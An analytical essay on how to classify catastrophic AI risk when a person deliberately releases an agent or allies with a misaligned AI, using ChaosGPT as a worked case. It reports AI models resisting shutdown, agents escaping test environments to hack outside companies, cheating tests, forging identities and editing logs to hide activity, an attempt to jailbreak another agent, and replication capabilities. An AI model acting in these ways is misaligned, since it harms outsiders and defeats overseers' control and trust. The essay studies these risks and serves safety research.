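# Deliberately released AI and human alliances with misaligned AI as cases between misuse and misalignment

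## Misuse, misalignment and the cases that are both

Discussions of catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) usually divide the danger by where it comes from. A person may set out to do harm and use an AI as the means, which writers on the subject call misuse. Or an AI may pursue something that nobody wanted it to pursue, which they call misalignment. Published lists of AI risks differ in length and in much else, but this pair is nearly always on them. Ngo (2024), in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a conference talk, remarked that the other speakers could not agree whether there were three types of AI risk or four, and that all of them had at least these two. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people.)

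Some imagined catastrophes require both misuse and misalignment. Someone might deliberately release a dangerous AI and then be unable to stop it, or a political faction might ally with an AI that has its own goals and later no longer needs the faction. These cases involve both a guilty person and an AI that nobody controls, so it is not obvious whether to classify them as misuse or misalignment.

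### Terms

Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes using an AI. Fraudulent phone messages are an everyday example. Since April 2025, the US Federal Bureau of Investigation has recorded campaigns in which attackers use AI-generated voices to impersonate senior government officials, win the target's trust and then try to gain access to accounts, sensitive information or money. The voice software may work perfectly, and only the attackers intend harm. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists these campaigns under misuse and crime.

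Definitions of misuse differ. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out the approach of the AI company Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) count something as misuse only if the user acts against the developer's intent. Read literally, this excludes a developer who uses its own system to harm other people. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* uses a broader definition that includes reckless deployment without adequate safeguards, so a person can misuse an AI without wishing anyone harm. Below, "misuse" has the narrower meaning, which requires intent.

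Misalignment is an AI's pursuit of ends that its developers and users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach the spot rather than collect the coin, and during training the two looked identical. A more familiar example is a chat assistant that praises an argument when the user claims to like it and criticizes the same argument when the user claims to dislike it. Nobody asked for this flattery, but as Shah and colleagues explain, human raters may have scored answers higher when the answers matched their own views, and training then reinforced agreement.

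An AI can also do harm by mistake. Shah and colleagues treat mistakes as a separate category, in which the system had no way of knowing that its output would do damage. Their example is an AI that took a sarcastic remark for serious advice and recommended glue to make cheese stick to pizza. Mistakes can be hard to distinguish from misalignment. In July 2025 an agent on an online coding platform deleted a company's live database although the user had asked it to pause code changes. Nobody meant any harm, and the agent had been given the instruction, so the incident leans towards misalignment, but a confused system could have produced the same result.

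An autonomous agent is an AI system that plans and acts over many steps without a person approving each one. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying such agents, also requires that a language model direct the work, that the system keep a memory between sessions, and that it use outside tools and services. A chatbot that only answers questions does not qualify. *ASTELD* cites a scale of five levels of autonomy, from a tool that needs an instruction for every action to a system that runs with no human oversight. It puts OpenClaw, an agent already in use, as high as the fourth level, at which the agent breaks down a complex goal and carries it out from start to finish.

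A pessimist here is someone who thinks that AI much more capable than people will escape human control and probably kill everyone, unless people manage to do something they do not yet know how to do. Someone who expects mass unemployment and a wave of AI-assisted terrorism, but thinks developers will keep control of their systems, is not a pessimist in this sense.

### Four standard cases and two for comparison

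The first three cases below begin with a deliberate release, in which a person chooses to set an autonomous agent running beyond anyone's effective control. Case 4 is a human-AI alliance, in which a group of people and a misaligned AI cooperate, each expecting to gain power. Cases A and B are the pure types, included for comparison.

| Case | What happens | What the people want | What the AI ends up pursuing |
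|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone releases an agent with orders to destroy humanity | Human extinction | The orders it received |
| 2 | Someone releases an agent to commit a limited crime such as extortion, and it goes on to other things | Money | Ends of its own |
| 3 | Someone who believes that AI should be free releases an agent with no harmful orders, and it does harm | Freedom for the AI | Ends of its own |
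| 4 | A faction allies with a misaligned AI to take power, and the AI then discards the faction | Power | Ends of its own |
| A | People use an AI to do harm and stay in control throughout | Harm | What they tell it to do |
| B | An AI does harm although nobody meant any | Useful work | Ends that nobody intended |

In case 1, whether the agent is misaligned depends on whose wishes it is measured against. It obeys the person who released it, so it is aligned with that person's wishes, but it is badly misaligned with those of its developers and nearly everyone else. Bengio and colleagues allow for this in their glossary, where misalignment may refer to the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. Case 1 differs from ordinary misuse because nobody, including the releaser, can call the agent back. An anonymous stunt in 2023 called ChaosGPT acted out the idea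 with a system far too weak to carry it through. But some people have had such a motive. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) recall the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 13 people with poison gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995 in the hope of bringing about the end of the world.

The first half of case 2 has already happened. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig described an operation it named JadePuffer. *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says* (Constantin, 2026) reported it as the first ransomware attack that an AI agent planned and executed from end to end. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) The agent got in through a known flaw in a popular software tool, stole credentials, moved to a database server, encrypted more than 1,300 configuration records and wrote the ransom note. When a login failed,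 it fixed the problem in 31 seconds.

The phrase "with no human at the keyboard" was true only of the technical work. Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian article *Перша автономна атака ШІ програми-вимагача потребувала контролю людини* ("First autonomous AI ransomware attack needed human control"), relays a clarification from Sysdig's Michael Clark that a person had set up and directed the operation, supplied its servers, chosen the victim and handed over database credentials that someone had obtained earlier. Cawley (2026), in *Experts warn of the first documented case of 'agentic ransomware'*, reports that the attack also lost the data it had encrypted, which left the victim with little reason to pay. None of these accounts describes the agent pursuing goals of its own, so JadePuffer belongs with case A. But the opening of case 2 already happens, because criminals now delegate whole attacks to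 agents. The open question is what a more capable agent would do once the attack was over.

In case 3, nobody wishes harm on anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues give several reasons why people might still release an agent. Some think AI development should go as fast as possible and without restriction. Others regard AIs as humanity's rightful successors, and Hendrycks and colleagues quote the AI scientist Richard Sutton as saying that "we should not resist succession". People also grow attached to chatbots, and some may come to demand that their companions have rights or run free. Sutton's statement shows that the belief behind case 3 has respectable adherents, but not that any of them plан to act on it by releasing an agent. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss all this under malicious use, even though the releaser in case 3 has no malice. Case 3 involves no misuse on the narrow definition, but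 it may well on the Center on Long-Term Risk's wider one, since the release is reckless.

Shah and colleagues describe a small-scale version of case 4, in which a misaligned AI recruits a malicious person to smuggle out its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model and let anyone who has them run a copy. They call this a combination of misuse and misalignment. Ngo calls the large-scale version a "misaligned coalition" of humans and AIs that tries to grab power by illegitimate means, and argues that outsiders mostly don't need to know which members are in charge. This matters greatly to the human faction, however, because it joins believing that it will share the winnings.

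The faction does not want extinction either. *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, an essay on existential risk ("x-risk"), objects to the dichotomy on similar grounds. It argues that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and would accept some risk to it in return for a large personal benefit. The word "misuse" brings to mind a supervillain, and "accident" suggests bad luck that no one could have foreseen. Neither word fits the extortionist of case 2 or the faction of case 4, who intend some harm but much less than the harm that follows.

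For case A at full scale, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes wars in which AI speeds up weapons development, automates command and makes new means of mass destruction possible, all while doing what its owners ask. Case B can arise in ordinary software development, without a war or a criminal. Shah and colleagues describe an AI that writes software and is rewarded for how many of its code changes go live. It learns to get changes accepted, which is not quite the same as writing good code. As its developers come to trust it, they give it wider permissions and check it less. It then slips in a security hole that lets it release code without review.

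### Why the filing matters

People divide the total risk of catastrophe among causes such as misuse and misalignment because the remedies differ. Shah and colleagues group risks by who has the bad intent, because defences against a hostile person differ from defences against a hostile AI. For misuse, they propose guarding the model's weights, limiting dangerous abilities to vetted users and watching for abuse. For misalignment, they propose better supervision during training and, in case that fails, safeguards that treat the AI as an untrusted insider. Their plan does not cover mistakes or the failures of whole social systems. A danger's category can therefore determine which team at a company works on it, or whether any team does. Shah and colleagues warn that their categories overlap, and recommend using the defences for each relevant category in mixed cases.

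Law makes a similar distinction. Hendrycks and colleagues propose restricted access and legal liability for developers to address malicious use, but mainly technical research to address rogue AIs. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts risks by who or what is primarily responsible, in order to find points where someone could intervene, and acknowledges that misuse can enable misalignment. Governments also have to decide how much to do. Bengio and colleagues write that a clear understanding of the risks will let institutions act in proportion to each risk's severity and likelihood. Doing so requires at least a rough ranking of the risks.

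Funding is hard to divide between misuse and misalignment because work on one risk can worsen the other. An AI that reliably does what its user wants is more useful to a user who wants to cause a catastrophe. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, but that other approaches could in principle avoid this. A funder who believes that misuse hardly matters will fund those techniques without considering the side effect.

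Ngo would rather give up the distinction. Once AIs are agents, misusing one means telling it to go and do something, and from then on the episode looks much like one in which the AI went wrong unprompted. The technical work also overlaps, since searching a model for hidden triggers planted by a saboteur resembles searching for a model that will one day change its behaviour on its own. This is a good argument against having two separate research programmes, but a weaker one against counting misuse and misalignment separately, because some measures still work against only one of them. Checking customers' identities, for example, might stop the releaser in case 1 but would do nothing in case B, where the developer itself runs the AI.

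Pessimists tend to put nearly all of the danger under misalignment and very little under misuse. If they count cases 1 to 4 as misalignment, their low figure for misuse may mislead people who rely on it. Suppose, for illustration, that a pessimist puts the chance of catastrophe at 80 per cent, with 77 percentage points for misalignment and 3 for misuse, and that cases 1 to 4 make up 10 of the 77. A legislator who sees only the 3 may conclude that there is little to gain from watching for people who would release or ally with a dangerous AI, although such people are involved in the cases that make up another 10 points. The pessimist can answer that stopping them would gain little, because some other uncontrolled AI would soon cause the same catastrophe. That answer might justify the count, or it might only explain why the pessimist finds it natural.

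## Establishing the facts of a case, with ChaosGPT as the example

People who disagree about whether an episode was misuse or misalignment may disagree about the categories, or they may believe different things about what happened, so it is best to establish the facts first. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls the work of reconstructing what happened in one event, and why, single-incident causal analysis. It describes the analysis of AI incidents as a young field.

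Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a method for investigating incidents that involve AI agents. They borrow from fields such as aviation, where investigators look for a chain of causes rather than a single culprit. Some causes lie in how developers trained and set up the agent, some in the task, tools and information it had at the time, and some in its own mistakes in understanding or decision-making. In one of their examples, an agent sends a user's private data to a stranger because a web page contained hidden instructions. Both the page and the developer's failure to filter what the agent reads are causes.

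This scheme mostly concerns the agent and its surroundings. A case that may involve a guilty person also needs questions about the person, so a fuller list would be:

1. Who built the system? The model, the software around it and any later changes may come from different people.
2. Who set it running? This may be someone with no connection to the builders.
3. What did that person tell it to do? The orders are good evidence of what the person wanted, although people also give orders they do not mean.
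4. Which safeguards did someone remove? A person who switches one off after reading a warning is at least careless.
5. What did the system do beyond its orders? If the answer is nothing, there is little reason to think that it had ends of its own.
6. Who could have stopped it? If someone could have done so easily, it was not a deliberate release in the full sense.
7. What harm followed?

ChaosGPT is a good case to practise on because it was small and public. Even so, some of the answers are uncertain.

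### The program and its operator

Three parties helped build ChaosGPT. OpenAI made the underlying language model. A free program called Auto-GPT turned the model into an agent. Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, traces the program to Toran Bruce Richards, a developer in Edinburgh who put it online on 30 March 2023. Richards intended it for peaceful uses. An early description, preserved in the LessWrong forum discussion *auto gpt open sourced disaster*, presents it as a way to develop and manage businesses. The third party was an anonymous person who modified Auto-GPT, named the result ChaosGPT and set it running. The news reports do not describe the modification.

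An ordinary chatbot answers a message and waits for the next one. Auto-GPT kept a language model working by repeatedly prompting it to choose another step. Yang, Yue and He (2023), in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, describe how it worked. The user supplied only a high-level goal at the start. At each step the model wrote its "thoughts", its reasoning, a plan and a criticism of its own approach, and chose an action such as a web search. The program carried out the action and returned the result to the model, which began the next step. The model could retrieve earlier results from a memory.

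Futurism reproduced ChaosGPT's first round of output. Under "thoughts", the program wrote that it needed to find the most destructive weapons available. Its plan was to search Google for them, write an article about the results, and work out how to include the weapons in its long-term planning. Under "criticism", it wrote that it would need help from other GPT systems.

Auto-GPT normally needed a person's approval before it acted. According to its documentation, the user typed "y" to authorize a command, "n" to quit, or a number to authorize several commands at once. "Continuous mode" let the program act without approval. The documentation advised against using it, since the AI might "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorise". ChaosGPT's operator used it anyway. Inquirer Technology's *ChaosGPT Says It Wants To “Destroy Humanity”* (2023) reported that the demonstration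 video began with the words "Continuous mode: Enabled" and a warning that the mode was potentially dangerous.

Hendrycks and colleagues add that the project bypassed the AI's safety filters. This is true in that the model played a part one would expect it to refuse. But the news reports don't describe anyone disabling a filter, and judging by the events in the video, some of the model's training still worked.

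### What happened

The video appeared on 5 April 2023 under the title *ChaosGPT: Empowering GPT with Internet and Memory to Destroy Humanity*. It ran for about 25 minutes and drew over 119,000 views in a week, according to Know Your Meme, a site that documents internet fads.

The operator gave the program five goals: to destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos and destruction, control humanity through manipulation, and attain immortality. IFLScience printed each goal with its accompanying explanation. The program was to destroy humanity because it saw people as a threat to its survival, and to cause chaos because it enjoyed doing so. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* reported that the program was also assigned the character of a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI". Its instructions supplied these hostile motives, so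 its threatening output is not evidence that the model had hostile goals of its own.

Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023), which came out a day after the video, describes what followed. ChaosGPT searched for the most destructive weapons and learned about the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb the Soviet Union tested in 1961, from a news article. It started a second agent, running on OpenAI's older model GPT-3.5, to do more research on weapons. The second agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT then tried to deceive it and told it to ignore its programming. When this failed, ChaosGPT went back to searching by itself.

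ChaosGPT also posted on Twitter. One tweet called the Tsar Bomba the most powerful nuclear device ever created and asked "what would happen if I got my hands on one?" Another said that humans were destructive and selfish and had to be eliminated. When Vice reported on the program, these two tweets were its only effect on the world, and the account had 19 followers. Publicity later raised that number to more than 7,000, according to IFLScience. The Decoder noticed that the program, though ordered to exterminate people, had planned to manipulate them only within the law.

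None of this clearly goes beyond ChaosGPT's orders. Nobody had specifically told it to deceive another agent, but manipulation was one of its goals, and the attempt served the others. Ezell and colleagues mention an incident in which a user gave an agent remote access to a computer, and the agent made unintended changes that left the machine unusable. ChaosGPT's operator, by contrast, got a poor attempt at roughly what the goals described.

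Small details of the story are unclear. Vice reports that the program decided to tweet before it approached the second agent, while IFLScience reports that it turned to Twitter only after the approach failed. News reports said the program posted the tweets, but the Twitter account would have looked the same if an operator had copied out the program's text by hand. Logs could settle such points, and Auto-GPT's documentation mentions a folder where the program kept them. Ezell and colleagues complain that public incident databases usually lack this sort of record, because reporting is voluntary and the material may be sensitive.

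### GPT-3.5 or GPT-4

Reports also differ on which model ChaosGPT ran on. The Decoder named GPT-3.5. IFLScience and Futurism described Auto-GPT as a GPT-4 program, and Hendrycks and colleagues seem to assume GPT-4 too, since they introduce ChaosGPT as coming a month after that model's release.

ChaosGPT may have run on either GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. Auto-GPT's documentation says that by default it used GPT-4 to generate its main text and GPT-3.5 for lesser jobs such as summarizing files. It also had a GPT-3.5-only mode for people who did not yet have access to GPT-4. The second agent's use of GPT-3.5 therefore doesn't establish which model the main program used. The Decoder's report is the most direct evidence, because it names GPT-3.5 for this run, while the other sources only describe Auto-GPT in general. But The Decoder also introduced Auto-GPT as a program for models like GPT-3.5, although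 its maker advertised it as a showcase for GPT-4, so the detail may be an assumption. The evidence leans slightly towards GPT-3.5 but doesn't settle the matter. Either the command that started the program or OpenAI's billing records would settle it.

Auto-GPT performed much better with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5. Yang and colleagues tested it with each model on a simulated shopping site, where it had to buy a product that matched a description, and in a text game about household chores. It succeeded in 12 per cent of the shopping tasks and 7.5 per cent of the chores with GPT-3.5, compared with 24 per cent and 48.5 per cent with GPT-4. If ChaosGPT ran on GPT-3.5, its failure is even weaker evidence of what the best agent of April 2023 could have done.

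### Control and harm

The operator could have stopped ChaosGPT at any time by pressing Ctrl+C. A participant in *ChaosGPT*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, pointed out that closing the laptop would probably have worked too, and doubted that the program was still running. OpenAI could also have stopped it by cutting off the account, because the model ran on OpenAI's servers and every step required a new paid request to them. One of the LessWrong commenters observed that an agent of this kind would have to break into OpenAI before it could escape.

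An agent built on an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, has no such weak point. The investor Nathan Benaich told Kahn in April 2023 that free models might one day match GPT-4 and power agents like these. The operator could still stop such an agent by turning off their own computer, unless the agent had copied itself to other computers. ChaosGPT never came close to copying itself, so it was only an imitation of a deliberate release.

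No one reported any harm beyond some unpleasant tweets. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose definitions Ezell and colleagues adopt, counts an event as an AI incident only if it leads to harm such as injury, disrupted infrastructure, violated rights or damaged property. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a hazard. ChaosGPT was not an incident, and it barely qualifies as a hazard, since the program could search Google but had no plausible way to obtain a bomb. Giving the same orders to a much more capable agent would easily qualify as a hazard.

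### A joke or a warning

Many people took ChaosGPT as a joke. A user in Auto-GPT's chat group posted the video with the comment "This is not funny", but Vice's writer thought it was, at least for the time being. Hendrycks and colleagues note that ChaosGPT could not make successful long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread.

Tests of Auto-GPT support this. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) is a set of questions that are simple for people but take several steps to answer, such as finding the enrolment of a particular clinical trial on a government website. People got 92 per cent of them right. *MMAC-Copilot* (2024) lists a score of 5 per cent for Auto-GPT with GPT-4, against 4 per cent for GPT-4 alone, so the loop of thoughts and plans added almost nothing. Since Auto-GPT usually failed to look up facts and scored zero on the hardest questions, it was not going to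 acquire a nuclear weapon.

These scores are for 2023 agents, however. By October 2025, the best agents scored about 65 per cent on the public portion of the same test, according to *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), and by July 2026 an agent could carry out the technical work of the ransomware attack described earlier. A single hobbyist's run is weak evidence even about 2023. Yang and colleagues found that Auto-GPT did much better once they showed it a few examples of how to use its tools, and nobody knows whether ChaosGPT's operator did this. We can't infer from the episode whether a later agent with the same goals would fail.

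Others saw ChaosGPT as a warning about people. *AI Safety Newsletter #2*, from the research organization Center for AI Safety, connected it with the "unilateralist's curse". When many people are each able to do something, it happens if even one of them chooses to, however sensible the rest are. If someone builds an AI that can cause severe harm, only one person has to ask it to. Futurism likewise found the human motivation more worrying than anything the AI had achieved. The dates give this view some support, since someone had already typed "destroy humanity" by the time the video appeared, six days after Auto-GPT became public.

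But the operator had little reason to expect that typing the order would do anything, and behaved more like an entertainer than like someone with a plan. The program had a villain's personality and a rhyme about destroying humans, and it announced its intentions to the public, which a serious conspirator would avoid. The operator may also have meant it as a warning. One LessWrong commenter welcomed it on those grounds, arguing that the model was too dumb to succeed and that showing how easily someone could make an AI try would raise public concern. ChaosGPT shows that someone will give such an order when it is easy, apparently harmless and likely to attract attention, but not that the same person would give it to an agent that could carry it out. Aum Shinrikyo, which killed people, is much better evidence that some people want the world to end.

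Even if ChaosGPT was a joke, its operator switched off human approval despite a plain warning, and the stunt was harmless only because the program was weak. Someone who repeats it with a stronger agent, and underestimates that agent, could do as much damage as someone who intends harm. This would not be misuse on the narrow definition, because the joker intends no harm. An estimate of how many people might release a dangerous agent should therefore include those who don't believe it is dangerous, who probably far outnumber people who want humanity destroyed.

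## Judging the danger of a deliberate release

The danger of a deliberate release depends on how many people would attempt one and on what the agent could do before anyone stopped it. ChaosGPT had a willing operator but could do almost nothing. Agents have improved greatly since 2023, so judging the danger today requires newer evidence.

### Who would do it

*Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) gives four reasons why people might free an AI on purpose. A company might put one in charge of its business because competitors were doing so. Financial firms already trusted trading programs with enormous sums, although a software glitch had cost Knight Capital $440 million in 2012. People might come to think it wrong to keep an AI confined. Researchers might release a system because they believed it was too weak to be dangerous, or because they wrongly believed they had made it safe. And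 someone close to death, or on the losing side of a war, might free an AI because a small chance that it would save them seemed better than near-certain death. A 2018 chapter, which its author summarized in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, adds crime and terrorism as further reasons.

Hendrycks and colleagues list resentment and a wish to do harm as motives, in addition to the beliefs and sympathies described under case 3. Their list and Sotala's both include criminals and sympathizers. Only Sotala's list includes profit and misplaced confidence, probably because Hendrycks and colleagues were writing about malicious use, while Sotala wanted to know how an AI could come to act freely at all.

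Profit and confidence are surely the most common motives, since companies run agents for both reasons every day. But most of these companies expect to be able to switch their agents off, so they are not deliberately releasing them. They come close to deliberate release when they give up the ability to intervene, as ChaosGPT's operator did by turning off human approval.

Motive also affects what happens after the release. A careless owner will probably help to stop the agent once it starts doing damage. Someone who wants mass death will choose the strongest model available, pay for its computers and hide it. A sympathizer might do the same to protect the AI from being shut down, and could be just as dangerous. The threat of prison would do little to deter a dying person from any of this.

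Solving the technical problem of alignment would not remove the people who might deliberately release a dangerous AI. Bengio (2023) points out in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that even if researchers knew how to build a safe superintelligent AI, it is unclear how they would prevent others from building a dangerous one. Hatred, cults and psychotic episodes already lead to violence. Bengio thinks the damage has been limited because people in such states are fairly rare and usually lack the means to kill on a large scale. A publicly available recipe for a dangerous AI would give them the means, and they could state its goal in ordinary language.

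The danger depends heavily on how many people have access. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in ten million would release a dangerous agent in a given year if they could. If a thousand people can, the chance that any of them does so that year is about 1 in 10,000. If 100 million people can, we should expect about ten releases a year. Nobody knows the true rate, and the people with access to the best models are not a random sample of humanity. But even if the rate is very low, releases become likely once enough people have access.

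### What a released agent would need

Most releases would do little harm if the agent were easy to stop or not very capable. Sotala argues that to be dangerous, an AI would only need to be good enough at one or two things that can do great damage, such as hacking, manipulating people or biological warfare. How capable it must be depends on the defences it faces. An agent that could have crippled hospitals in 2023 might fail against hospitals that use AI to find and fix their own weaknesses.

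To remain a danger for long, the agent would also need computers to run on, money to pay for them and some way of surviving attempts to shut it down. *RepliBench*, published in April 2025 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures several of the abilities this would take. Its 20 groups of tasks cover obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, copying the model to other computers and keeping it running there. In 15 of the groups, the best of the five models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, this was true in 9 groups. The models had most trouble passing the identity checks that some service providers require and setting up copies that would keep running reliably.

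Leading models' success rate on self-replication tests rose from about 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. These tests cover separate steps in controlled settings, but an agent in the real world would have to complete all the steps in a row. Hetzscholdt (2026) wrote in September, in *AI shutdown stops being a reliable universal control by roughly 2027–2032*, that no leading model could yet do this. But that newsletter gives the same two obstacles as *RepliBench*, identity checks and durability, so it may be relying on results well over a year old.

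In a deliberate release, a person can remove the first obstacle by passing an identity check, opening an account and giving the model the password. *RepliBench* warned that models might soon be able to replicate with human help. A test in which the model works alone is therefore a reasonable guide to an accidental escape, but it overstates the difficulty of a deliberate release.

Computing power is a more serious constraint. A small model runs on an ordinary computer, but the strongest open-weight models, such as Kimi K3, need expensive hardware and considerable skill to set up. A rich releaser could buy the hardware, but an agent that had to find its own would compete with paying customers for it. If the agent hijacked someone else's machine to run a huge model at full power, the owner would probably notice.

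*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether models could make money by running a small business. Each model started with $500 and managed a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. But it was unreliable. In one run it decided that the business had closed, and when the daily fee continued, it tried to report a crime to the FBI. Today's models are far stronger, and a released agent could also make money through crime. The Hacker News reported in September 2026 that a profit-seeking criminal's autonomous AI agents had compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. Stolen credentials can be sold, though in that case the proceeds would go to the criminal rather than the agents.

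*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) describes experiments in which models were given a series of simple maths problems and, partway through, a notice that the computer would soon shut down. Several models disabled the shutdown mechanism so that they could finish, sometimes even when their instructions told them not to interfere with it. The highest rate at which any model did this under any set of instructions was 97 per cent. This shows that a model can resist shutdown simply because it has a task to complete, without being told to survive. The experimenters could have turned off the computer at any time, so the results don't show that a model could survive a serious attempt to stop it.

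Hetzscholdt explains that stopping an agent can mean several things. Ending one running program is trivial, but finding every copy is harder, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Hetzscholdt expects shutdown to stop being reliable for some systems between 2027 and 2032. An agent would also last longer if nobody noticed it. *Agentic-AI/LLM 'misbehavior' or 'going rogue'*, a thread on Physics Forums, relays the findings of a May 2026 report by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR's researchers thought that no model they had studied could hide rogue activity on a large scale, but warned that this could change without better security and monitoring. Those models dated from February and March, and newer ones have since overtaken them.

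### How far behind the open models are

A releaser who plans ahead would probably choose an open-weight model, since no company can cut off an agent built on one. The best open-weight models are somewhat weaker than the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed by about three months on average. AISI's trends report gave a gap of four to eight months.

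By these estimates, if the delay between closed and open-weight models has not changed, open-weight models about as capable as the closed ones of July 2026 should appear between October 2026 and March 2027. The estimates rest largely on benchmarks, and open models may do worse at long, messy tasks than their scores suggest. Even so, a worrying ability in a closed model is likely to be available to everyone within a year or so. Governments and companies can use that time to repair the weaknesses that the closed model revealed, and the repairs will help against criminals, people who deliberately release AI, and AI agents acting without orders.

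### Attacks that people ordered

The best evidence outside the laboratory of what agents can do comes from real attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a spying campaign that used its model Claude. Chinese state-sponsored hackers targeted about 30 organizations and got into a small number, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning*. Anthropic estimated that agents did 80 to 90 per cent of the work under human supervision. The company then banned the accounts. Security experts had previously expected fully autonomous attacks to be 12 to 18 months away, according to Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025).

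The next large case came sooner than that. On 12 August 2026 the Israeli security company Dream described an attack on a government in Asia, which the Financial Times identified as Taiwan's. Up to eight AI agents worked at once over four days in July. According to CNN's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026), the agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into 85 user accounts and took 2,500 personnel records. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) gives the same figures, citing the Financial Times. The agents looked up new techniques when an approach failed, and the operation spread to government suppliers, a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies.

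Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed that overseas hackers had attacked government agencies in July with the help of agents such as OpenClaw. But the detailed figures come from Dream, the company that found the attackers' working files. Dream declined to share the data when Blanchard and Satter asked to see it for *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026).

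It is less certain how autonomous the attack was. CNN's experts believed it was the first fully autonomous attack on a government, but the ministry described a mixture of manual work and AI assistance. Dream called the attack "near-autonomous", as quoted in CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*. It added that people need to carefully adjust a system this good. Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep told Blanchard and Satter that somebody still had to choose the target and set the objective. These accounts are compatible if people built the system, gave it a target and an objective, and then let it make most of the decisions during the attack.

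The Taiwan case therefore resembles JadePuffer, the ransomware attack described earlier, more than a deliberate release, because people wanted the information and used agents to collect it. Dream wrote that "the attacker" went beyond the primary targets, which could mean either the people or their software. If the agents added the energy companies without being told to, the operators had given up some control. But none of the accounts describes agents that the operators could not stop.

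It would also help to know which model the agents used. CyberScoop reports that the hackers used open-source models and two free programs for running agents, Hermes and OpenClaw. CNN mentions only open-source agents, and a free agent program can run on a company's closed model, as Auto-GPT did. The hackers got past a model's safeguards by presenting the work as an authorized security test, which would be possible with either an open or a closed model. If the model was open-weight, no company could have ended the operation by banning an account, the way Anthropic ended one in 2025.

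Agents have also become fast. David Kennedy, a security specialist and former US National Security Agency employee, described on television an attack on a customer in which more than 30 types of agent got in, stole data and encrypted the whole file system within 14 minutes. According to Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA, stole data* (2026), the company noticed nothing for about four and a half hours. Kennedy did not name the company, so this is one investigator's account. If it is accurate, an agent would not need to survive for months to be dangerous, because it could do serious damage long before anyone tried to shut it down.

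### Intrusions that nobody ordered

In the laboratory incidents of 2026, by contrast, nobody told the agents to attack outsiders. The best known began as a test of hacking ability at OpenAI, in which the models were looking for a way to do well. Chan reports in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents hacked a private company* that they broke out of the test environment, gained wider access to OpenAI's internal systems and then broke into Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models and data.

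Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) quotes findings from METR's investigation of the week from 7 to 13 July. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. The scale surprised Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators. The agents had worked out a general way of cheating that would give them the answer to any task in the test, whereas Cotra had assumed that they wanted to steal the answers.

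AISI had an incident of its own while testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that the activity targeted real people and organizations. Techdirt recounts that in the most serious sequence, an agent invented several human identities to persuade a volunteer to accept harmful code into a public software project. When someone challenged it, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. AISI noticed because the agent's workaround for a network restriction set off a security alert.

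Other companies and several government bodies were also affected. *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) covers three US agencies. *The ‘WarGames’ problem* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026) reports that Claude entered the systems of four companies, and that Google's Gemini entered those of three during security experiments. It also cites a report that the AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents.

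These incidents are better evidence about misalignment than the Taiwan attack, because the agents did things their developers clearly did not want. They are also relevant to deliberate release, because someone who releases an agent to commit a limited crime, as in case 2, may assume it will do nothing else. The OpenAI agents were given a much less harmful task, passing a test, but still attacked a company that had nothing to do with the test, and a criminal's agent would start with fewer restraints.

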